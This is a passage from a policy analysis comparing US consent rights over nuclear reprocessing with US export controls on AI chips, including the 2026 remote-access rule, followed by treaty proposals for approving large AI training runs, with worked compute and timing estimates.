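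The United States therefore never had to refuse a formal Korean request, just as it never had to refuse India over Tarapur. American delay is only part of the explanation. Orta also blames a dispute over reactor designs between the American company Westinghouse and South Korea's state nuclear operator, which distracted both governments. South Korea also could not show, after ten years of joint research, that its preferred method worked well enough to build.

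### The promise of October 2025

Trump met President Lee Jae Myung at Gyeongju on 29 October 2025. In a fact sheet two weeks later, the White House said that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, but that this must be consistent with the existing agreement and subject to American law, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025).

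This was a large change of policy, because previous administrations had turned down Korean requests for decades. But it gave South Korea no new legal rights, since the agreement it referred to contains no advance consent for reprocessing at home. Wi Sung-lac, South Korea's national security adviser, acknowledged the next day that the two sides would have to negotiate changes. Lee later described a more specific deal, a 50-50 joint venture to process fuel, according to The New York Sun's *American Nuclear Fuel Deal With Seoul Threatens To Raise Tensions*. The fact sheet did not mention a joint venture.

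The same document covered $350 billion of Korean investment in the United States, lower American tariffs, and American approval for South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines made the civil request harder to defend, because asking for enrichment and submarine reactors in the same negotiation invites the suspicion that the two are connected. The 2015 agreement bars South Korea from using material covered by it "for any military purpose", so uranium from a plant approved under that agreement could not fuel the submarines. Seoul has said it wants to buy the fuel from the United States.

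Korean politics added to the doubts. Yoon Suk Yeol, Lee's predecessor, had suggested that the country might need nuclear weapons, and in December 2024 the US Energy Department put South Korea on a list of "sensitive" countries. Lee opposes such weapons, but Davenport (2025) pointed out in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* that the public debate continues. She also cautioned that the usual remedy, a US demand for the return of its material, might come too late if South Korea decided to build a bomb. In January 2026 four Democratic senators wrote to Trump with concerns about his promise.

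### Talks begin and stall

Formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026 and lasted two days. Allison Hooker, the Under Secretary of State who led the American side, called them a success. Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, described three legal routes under discussion: a full revision of the agreement, a partial amendment, or new implementing rules under the current text.

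Congress could scrutinize a revised agreement, which would get the full 90-day review, more closely than a subsequent arrangement under the 2015 text, which would get only the 15-day wait. But the 2015 text makes consent depend on satisfactory studies, and the main study was inconclusive.

By mid-July the talks were moving much more slowly than expected, according to the Korean news service Newspim (2026). Eliot Kang, a former US non-proliferation official, had warned in June that Korean talk of nuclear weapons could complicate matters (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

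Money became the larger obstacle. In September, disagreements over which country's reactor design to use and over a pyroprocessing business delayed a memorandum on $200 billion of Korean investment. *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나* (김, 2026) reports that the American side wanted to link the reprocessing business to that investment. American companies are now planning commercial plants to recycle spent fuel at home, with government support, so Washington can no longer argue, as Thomas Pickering did to the Indians in 1980, that it discourages other countries from doing something it does not do itself.

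In late October an American official in Seoul would say only that enrichment and reprocessing needed "additional discussions". *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) gives the most detailed account since then. The investment and security promises do not legally depend on each other, but South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that delays in investment had held up the security talks, which had effectively stalled after the first meeting in June. The Democrats' victory in the November elections worsened Seoul's prospects, because it will now need goodwill from a Congress whose majority distrusts both Trump's deals and the spread of enrichment.

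If South Korea eventually gets US consent by investing more in America, it will have met a condition that, unlike the one Carter set for Tokai, does nothing to reduce the risk of proliferation.

### The gold standard and the Saudi exception

South Korean negotiators cited Japan's consent throughout the talks from 2010 to 2015, as Gary Milhollin had predicted. South Korea still wants enrichment and reprocessing rights equal to Japan's, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korea seeks new nuclear deal with U.S*. Each consent gives the next applicant a precedent, and the United States has also tried to set a precedent against consent.

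In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess anything on its territory, so there is nothing for the United States to approve later. The country also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before receiving American nuclear exports. If the country breaks the promise, the United States may end cooperation and demand its material back. A State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard" in 2010.

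The standard did not spread far. Kerr and Nikitin record that the Obama administration decided in 2013 not to require every partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and to consider each country individually. Vietnam's agreement the next year contained only a political statement that Vietnam intended to buy its fuel on the international market. A clause in the Emirates' agreement allows the country to reopen the terms if another state in the region gets better ones.

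Saudi Arabia then got better terms. Under its agreement with the United States, signed on 22 July 2026, the two countries will study enrichment for two years. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, possibly in a plant using American technology, and to 20 per cent after a second study. According to press reports, American staff might run the plant as a "black box", keeping Saudi personnel away from the centrifuges. Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt an Additional Protocol. Instead, a special agreement gives IAEA inspectors extra access, but apparently only at sites involved in American cooperation.

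The day after the signing, Trump announced that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition, and Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August despite his announcement.

The Arms Control Association (2026) argues that the agreement will make a Saudi bomb more likely and weaken rules the United States itself promoted. The Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". The association notes that the United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, and it fears other suppliers will make similar exceptions for their friends. It also says the Emirates could now ask for new terms.

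Korean commentators responded to the deal within days. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that if Saudi Arabia could even be considered for enrichment, there was no credible reason to keep restricting South Korea. It pointed out that South Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty thirteen years before Saudi Arabia and had accepted the stricter inspections that Saudi Arabia refuses.

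Ellen Kim of the Korea Economic Institute, a Washington organisation that works on behalf of a South Korean state institute, was more cautious in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*. She expected opposition to the Saudi deal to carry over to South Korea's request even if the deal survived, and advised Seoul to emphasise its differences from Saudi Arabia and offer extra safeguards. This is probably the better tactic, because arguing that South Korea deserves whatever Saudi Arabia gets will not persuade members of Congress who think Saudi Arabia should get nothing.

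The editorial also overstates how generous the Saudi terms are. They provide for a study and then a possible written agreement, with enrichment capped at 20 per cent. South Korea has had much the same terms since 2015. The differences are that the Saudi study has a deadline, American technology may follow, and the inspections are weaker.

### Is the difference arbitrary?

Treating partners differently is defensible. American law requires officials to judge the risk of proliferation in each country, so it should produce unequal answers. Japan was already reprocessing fuel at Tokai when it received advance consent. South Korea has no reprocessing plant, so consent would help create a new capability in a country that once tried to build a bomb and faces a nuclear-armed enemy. It is also much easier to refuse a country before it builds a plant than to stop it afterwards.

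This explains the difference between South Korea and Japan in 1988 fairly well, but today's policy less well. Japan's consent covered Rokkasho, which did not exist then either. Japan's debate about nuclear weapons has since become more open, and the country has struggled to use the plutonium it has separated. India received consent after testing weapons and without joining the treaty. Saudi Arabia is hard to rank above South Korea on any measure of non-proliferation behaviour.

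Washington wanted something from each of the favoured countries at the time, such as good relations with Japan, a partnership with India, or Saudi business and recognition of Israel. That does not make each decision wrong, and South Korea's weak technical case would have been a fair reason to wait anyway. But it makes a refusal hard to explain to an ally, who can see that the stated reasons did not stop the United States elsewhere.

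The United States could answer the charge by publishing its conditions for advance consent and applying them to every country. Sensible conditions might include an Additional Protocol, a plant designed for inspection and a definite use for the plutonium. South Korea already meets the first and could plan for the second, while Japan would have trouble meeting the third.

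## American AI chips abroad: the nearest existing counterpart

No American law requires a foreign company to get approval for an AI training run as such. But large runs depend on chips covered by US export law, which can restrict what a buyer does with them long after the sale. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad has needed a US licence to supply large amounts of computing power from these chips to a Chinese company. This requirement is the closest existing counterpart to the American right over reprocessing, although it depends on who the customer is rather than how dangerous the customer's model might be.

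### Why the law controls chips

Training a large AI model takes so much arithmetic that it is practical only on many specialised chips working together. The American chip industry's association (SIA, 2025) calls these chips AI accelerators and notes that they often come with very fast memory. A company can easily copy software and data, but only a handful of firms can design or make the best chips. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer.

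The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules apply when a chip leaves the United States, when it later moves between foreign countries, and when its user or use changes within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so without this rule a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia might escape American control. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the foreign direct product rule applies to advanced chips going anywhere in the world.

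### Worldwide licensing, announced and abandoned

The United States has been tightening its controls on advanced chips for China since October 2022. In October 2024 it also created a way to approve foreign data centres in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) was meant to make exports to approved centres "quick and reliable" by removing the need for a separate licence for each shipment. This advance approval resembles the programmatic consents for Japan and Euratom, except that it goes to a company's data centre rather than a country.

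In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries than for others. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally had until 15 May to comply.

The Diffusion Rule also covered some of the models trained on the chips. It controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, noted that the bureau had written a new foreign direct product rule to extend this control to models made abroad. This is the closest American law has come to treating an AI model the way it treats plutonium from American fuel.

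Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights.

Policy towards China also changed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and Macau, and had them consider each application on its merits instead.

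### The Gulf deals

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration relied more on individual deals, particularly with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) compares four of these projects using public sources.

The oldest arrangement dates from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirates' leading AI company. An "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" governs the partnership. Despite its name, it is between the two companies, though both governments had a say in the negotiations. G42 agreed to screen out Chinese customers, and a joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to check compliance. If G42 breaks its promises, it may face financial penalties and arbitration in London. The companies have not published the agreement. In September 2024 the United States approved chips for a facility that Microsoft runs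 in the Emirates, with restrictions on who could use them and how.

The later deals are much larger. In May 2025 President Trump announced a partnership with the Emirates. Its main project is Stargate UAE, a campus that G42 is to build and fund. The first phase would hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Under a preliminary agreement, the United States might allow up to 500,000 advanced chips a year into the Emirates, four-fifths of them for American companies operating there. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company, planned to start with 18,000 GB300s.

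When Chavez wrote in October 2025, the two governments had not settled the security conditions for Stargate UAE. He expected licences for both Gulf countries to ban Chinese technology and personnel, and to require usage logs, audits and American inspections. These inspections could give American officials more access to a Gulf data centre than they would have to an Indian reprocessing plant. But the conditions were all meant to keep China away from the chips, and none would have required anyone to assess the risks of a model before training it.

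### Renting chips to Chinese companies

For years, American export controls did not cover rented computing. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not get a licence to import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a neighbouring country.

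The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to close this gap. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, wherever located, that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in group D:5. Countries in that group are under American arms embargoes. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Officials decide each application case by case.

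The licence applies to the export or transfer of the chips, not to the computing done on them. A Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States seems to fall outside the rule, because those chips never leave the country.

### What the threshold means in chips

The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. If the chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. The aggregate is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

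Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip that first went on sale in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, then 760 of them perform:

760 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

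It takes far fewer GB300s, the chips intended for the Gulf projects, to reach the threshold. The GB300's score is highest for 4-bit arithmetic, which it performs at about 15,000 trillion operations a second.

| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 989 | 2,500 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 60,000 |
| Chips at the threshold | 760 | 200 |
| 16-bit FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

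The GB300s do less 16-bit work at the threshold because their TPP reflects their extra speed at 4 bits. Many developers now train with shorter numbers, which let the same 200 chips perform many more operations. With 8-bit numbers, the chips would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations in the 90 days.

All these totals are far below the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model. A company would need about 32,500 H100s to reach that figure in 90 days, and with 760 it would take more than ten years. The licensing threshold therefore covers runs well below the largest. It is also small compared with a modern data centre. HUMAIN's first 18,000 GB300s would amount to 90 times the threshold, so HUMAIN would need a licence to rent just over 1 per cent of them to Chinese companies.

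The threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, not the customer's total computation. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year without a licence and perform nearly four times as many operations as 760 would in 90 days. But a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a week needs a licence, even if it only runs a finished model. The threshold would be a poor way to identify dangerous training runs, but a data centre can apply it without knowing what its customers are computing.

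### Linked sites, changes of use and recommender systems

To stop customers from staying under the threshold by dividing their work between sites, the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator needs a licence if a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in each of two linked centres, but apparently not if the centres are separate. The customer might still find ways to combine the results from separate centres. The firm advises companies to comment on how the bureau should add up computing power, because the rule could treat all the sites of a large operator as one.

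The duty to get a licence can also arise after the chips have arrived. Suppose a German data centre bought 2,000 H100s for European customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The centre's owner or operator must get a licence first, even though the chips stay where they are and the original exporter is no longer involved. This part of the rule most resembles consent to reprocessing, since the United States must approve a new use of something it has already allowed to be exported.

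Data centres that were already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos on a shopping site or social network. The bureau considers these systems less of a threat to national security. To qualify, a customer must use the computing only for this purpose, and there are reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). This exemption is the main part of the rule that depends on what the computing is for. It may also be one of the hardest parts to check, because chips used to train a recommender system can also train a general-purpose model.

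### Licences for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The bureau says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

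Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, provided that they report their exports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says they must do so monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. There is a reasonable security argument for the exemption, because American courts and regulators can reach the parent company. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage. The United States promised in its nuclear agreements with Japan and Euratom not to use its consent rights to seek such an advantage, and it has made no similar promise for AI chips.

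The rule also makes it harder for chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad if they are in countries that need a licence. It builds on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out the checks that factories and packaging companies should make on their customers.

### How far it resembles a consent right

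Like the nuclear consent right, the chip licence still applies to an American product in other countries and covers later changes in its use. It can also apply when the chip is built into a foreign-made machine. A foreign product with only a small share of American parts is normally exempt from the regulations, but the remote-access control has no such exemption. As with case-by-case consent to reprocessing, the applicant must wait for a decision, so officials can block an activity by not acting on the application.

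The legal basis is different. Japan and India accepted the American right in agreements they negotiated and signed, and could point to the text when they thought the United States was going too far. Singapore and Malaysia signed nothing comparable, and the United States imposed the chip rule alone, under a 2018 export control law, without asking for comments first. Companies and governments can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. A later administration could drop it just as quickly, as happened to the Diffusion Rule.

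The company applies for the licence, and the United States decides. The rule does not require approval from the government of the country where the data centre stands, or entitle that government to a say. It mentions host countries mainly as possible offenders. The bureau will watch for those that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. So the licence is often an additional approval for a company that already has its own government's permission to operate, but it does not require two governments to agree to a training run.

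The rule also does not cover most training runs. A French company could train a very dangerous model on 50,000 American chips in Norway without triggering the remote-access control, because the customer is not from a listed country, while the data centre would need a licence to let a Chinese company train a harmless model on 1,000 of them. The bureau is concerned that Chinese companies could train models that help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks. This is a real safety concern, but the bureau judges it by the customer's nationality. Neither the published threshold nor the customer test requires anyone to examine the model's abilities or the developer's precautions, as some proposals for approving training runs would.

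The nuclear right extends to the plutonium, but the chip licence covers only the chips now that the bureau has removed the control on model weights. A company that trains a model on American chips can generally keep and copy it without further US approval under the chip rule.

### Objections from companies and partners

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI) presents the rule as extending existing controls on shipments to cover rented computing. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, called the rule "an important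 step".

Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The companies have a fair complaint if the bureau now treats such projects as violations, since it had told them twice that supplying computing was not subject to its regulations. India made a similar complaint when Congress changed the terms for Tarapur's fuel, though India also had a signed supply agreement to rely on.

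The governments of the affected countries have mostly avoided attacking the rule. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their Singapore links to break other countries' laws, and defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was asking companies how the rule might affect investment. Serene Nah, who runs the American data centre company Digital Realty's business in Asia, pointed out that the rule was still interim.

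Singapore wants easier terms, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, has asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). By 18 November, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for this (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). Japan's utilities wanted something similar in the 1980s, when they were tired of asking for permission for each shipment. If Singapore gets a standing arrangement in return for checking its own companies, its government will have the role that the rule does not give it.

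China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but did not say what they would be.

### Diversion and enforcement

The United States issued the rule a few days after press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore. Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. It denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

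Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. Ang, citing The Straits Times, reports that they found unused server racks without chips, which suggested that the chips had never been installed there. In November, Malaysia was still checking whether chips imported into the country had since left. If the allegations are true, existing controls failed on a very large scale. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, $7.5 billion would buy nearly 190,000 chips.

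Chips are much easier to divert than spent fuel. They are not radioactive, and companies usually sell H100s in servers of eight, so reaching the threshold takes only 95 servers, which a few trucks could carry. No international body keeps an inventory of chips and checks it regularly, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The Gulf licences may provide for American inspections, but the November rule relies mainly on companies to investigate their customers and report what they find.

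Remote access is even harder to police, because nothing crosses a border for customs officers to inspect. A Chinese company might rent through an intermediary in a third country. The rule covers indirect access and requires data centres to look into who owns or controls their customers, but an operator that earns money from a customer has little reason to be thorough. Investigators may also arrive too late, because with ten times as many chips, the 90-day run in the example above would take about nine days, and the customer could then copy the finished model to China.

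The United States can punish a data centre by refusing it more chips. This threat is serious for a company that needs each new generation to stay competitive, but weak for a shell company set up only to pass on a single large order. American officials also depend on foreign authorities to investigate. Indonesian authorities raided the Megaspeed office, Malaysian customs officers are checking the imports, and Singapore has agreed to keep in contact with Washington about the Megaspeed case and another involving the server maker Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). All three countries now have companies that need American licences under a rule their governments did not help write.

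## Requiring two approvals for a training run: proposals, a worked design and objections

The American chip rule involves a second government in some computing abroad, but it depends on who the customers are, not what they train. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several international arrangements that cover the training itself. Only one of the leading proposals would require outside authorities to approve a run before it starts. Under the others, those authorities could pause a run, or would only check that national regulators were doing their job.

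No law in force in December 2026 appears to require permission to begin a large training run. The thresholds that governments have adopted so far impose lesser requirements. The European Union's AI Act puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a category with extra duties. A 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in 2025, made developers report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes both and notes that treaty proposals generally use lower thresholds.

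### Who would have to approve

The closest proposal to a dual-key rule comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the host country would first have to give a new technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the data centre, would then both have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes.

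A French developer would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments, and an American developer would need China's. The nuclear consent right has never worked this way, since no American plant has needed Japan's permission. The rule applies only to medium-sized runs, because the draft forbids the largest ones. The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe or give them a "presumption of approval", which would come close to programmatic consent. But the United States and China could each veto the exemption.

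Scholefield and colleagues would give the second authority the power to object. Above a computing threshold, an international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Until it did, the developer could continue, much as Japan can reprocess until somebody invokes the suspension clause.

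Three other proposals would limit the international body to verification. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national regulators, who might in time have to approve the largest runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards and inspect data centres, but it would not vote on individual runs. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that did not comply. Each run would need at most one approval, though a country's whole programme would depend on the agency finding it compliant. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out the largest runs in a joint project.

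*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or projects. National regulators would deal with the developers, partly to keep the developers' secrets from foreign inspectors. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. A country might have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic, and governments would have to act together to stop it.

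*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own developers to a shared standard, share the benefits of AI and keep advanced chips from countries that do not join. Inspectors and other members would check each country's compliance. O'Keefe also considers an international body that would regulate national AI industries directly, but writes that this "currently seems out of reach" because governments guard their sovereignty.

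Two further ideas are less developed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by a researcher named Robinson for a United Nations AI agency, which American and Chinese negotiators would set up in an initial form by 2028. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the computers would check the notice before giving access. The system would not require approval, but the board thinks it could lead to licensing.

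These authors borrow from the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. None of them appears to discuss American consent to reprocessing, although it is the part of nuclear practice in which a second government approves a particular step in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and does not mention reprocessing consent either. The comparison between reprocessing consent and training-run approval does not come from this literature, and none of these authors has endorsed it.

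### A run under case-by-case consent

Suppose that a developer in a partner country wants to carry out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 American H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips would need:

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 293 days

Suppose also that the partner has signed an agreement, like those under Section 123, promising that nobody will use American chips for a run above 10²⁶ FLOP without the approval of both governments. The developer would first give its own regulator the plan for the run, its security arrangements and its reasons for thinking the run acceptably safe. If the regulator approved, the partner's government would ask for American consent.

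Washington could then follow the steps in Section 131, with the Commerce Department in place of the Energy Department. The waits would be up to 60 days for a risk assessment, 15 days after the decision is published, and 15 days before Congress, counted only while it is in session. Taken one after another, they would total up to 90 days, or more if Congress was in recess. Officials would also need time to decide, and Section 131 sets no deadline for that. Tokyo Electric's request to send fuel to Britain in 1978 was still undecided after seven months.

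The developer could use the chips for other work in the meantime, but its plan would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a competitor starting 90 days later could match the planned model with about a quarter less computation, and one starting seven months later would need only about half as much. Spent fuel does not become outdated in this way, and the British did not plan to reprocess Tokyo Electric's fuel for about ten years anyway. A delay in approval could therefore amount to a refusal for an AI developer, even though it was only a nuisance to a nuclear utility.

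In return, the second government would see the plan before anyone carried it out, and a developer that expected to apply again would have a reason to be candid. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe this effect in drug regulation. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator.

The consent would have to specify what counts as the same run, because developers often adjust their methods during training. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would approve a list of small changes in advance, and developers would report each change when they made it. A larger change would presumably need a new decision. The agreement would also have to cover where the developer may store the finished weights, who may receive them and whether anyone may train them further. American law covers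 separated plutonium in much the same way.

The limited determination for Tokai suggests a variation in which American officials would approve only the first 10²⁶ FLOP of a run, which would take 29 days, and have experts test the partly trained model before approving more. The officials could then base their decision on test results as well as a forecast. However, each pause would delay the developer, and the partly trained model might already be worth stealing.

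### The same run under programmatic consent

An agreement modelled on Japan's would avoid the wait. The two governments would list the partner's data centres in an annex, and the United States would consent in advance to runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP at any of them. The partner could add a data centre by sending a notice of its location, owner and number of chips. The United States would have to acknowledge the notice and could not refuse it. The partner would regularly report its chips and large runs, and either government could suspend the consent in an exceptional case.

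The developer could then start as soon as its own regulator agreed. No American official would need to review the plan first, so the second approval would cover the partner's facilities and rules instead of the run.

The timetable used with Japan would be far too slow for a training run. The United States and Japan exchange inventories once a year, and a 293-day run could start and finish between two reports. The draft treaty requires an updated register of chips every 90 days, but the data centre could complete 31 per cent of the run in that time. If the two governments consulted for 60 days before a suspension, the developer could complete another fifth of it. The six months' notice now required to end the agreement with Japan would cover more than 60 per cent of the run.

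Finke (2026) recommends in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that countries be able to leave an AI treaty on four months' notice. He chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members would not want to remain bound while a country outside the treaty caught up. In four months, the 100,000 chips could complete 41 per cent of the run.

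A thirty-year consent would make little sense. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP three years after the governments signed would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at signing. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, they would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. The draft treaty allows for such changes. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for thirty days. The United States and China would then both have to agree to keep the change.

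The grounds for suspension would also need rewriting, because an AI developer could obey every rule and still produce a model with unexpected abilities. A useful clause would let either government suspend its consent because of a test result, without accusing the other of wrongdoing.

### Timely warning for a training run

The timely-warning test for reprocessing was *w* + *r* < *c*. For a training run, *w* would be the time until the second authority noticed that the run was unapproved or had departed from its terms, *r* the time needed to respond effectively, and *c* the time left before a dangerous model existed.

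For a run that starts from nothing:

*c* = *D* ÷ (*a* × *N* × *s*)

Here *D* is the computation needed to produce a dangerous model with today's methods, *N* is the number of chips and *s* is the useful speed of each. The factor *a* is the improvement in algorithms from today, so *a* = 3 after a year at the estimated rate. Suppose, using three invented figures, that *D* is 10²⁷ FLOP, detection takes 30 days and an effective response takes 60.

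| H100 chips | Algorithms | Time to a dangerous model (days) | Margin after 90 days (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | today's | 293 | 203 |
| 100,000 | a year better | 98 | 8 |
| 300,000 | today's | 98 | 8 |
| 300,000 | a year better | 33 | 57 too late |
| 1,000,000 | today's | 29 | 61 too late |

Faster chips have the same effect as more chips. Replacing the 100,000 H100s with as many GB300s would cut the 293 days to 116. A sudden advance in methods would be harder to prepare for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would cut the 293 days to 41. This is partly why their treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which the nuclear consent right never had to do.

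An altered run would leave less time than a new one. If a developer had permission for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and kept training past that limit, half the work would be done when the violation began, and *c* would be about 146 days. The violation would also be harder to spot, because everyone would expect the chips to be running. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, where it is and how much of it goes to training. They cannot yet reliably verify what is happening inside a model. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to notice that a run was too long than that the model was learning something dangerous.

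Secret data centres are a smaller worry for a run of this size. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to find sites with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at the speed assumed here.

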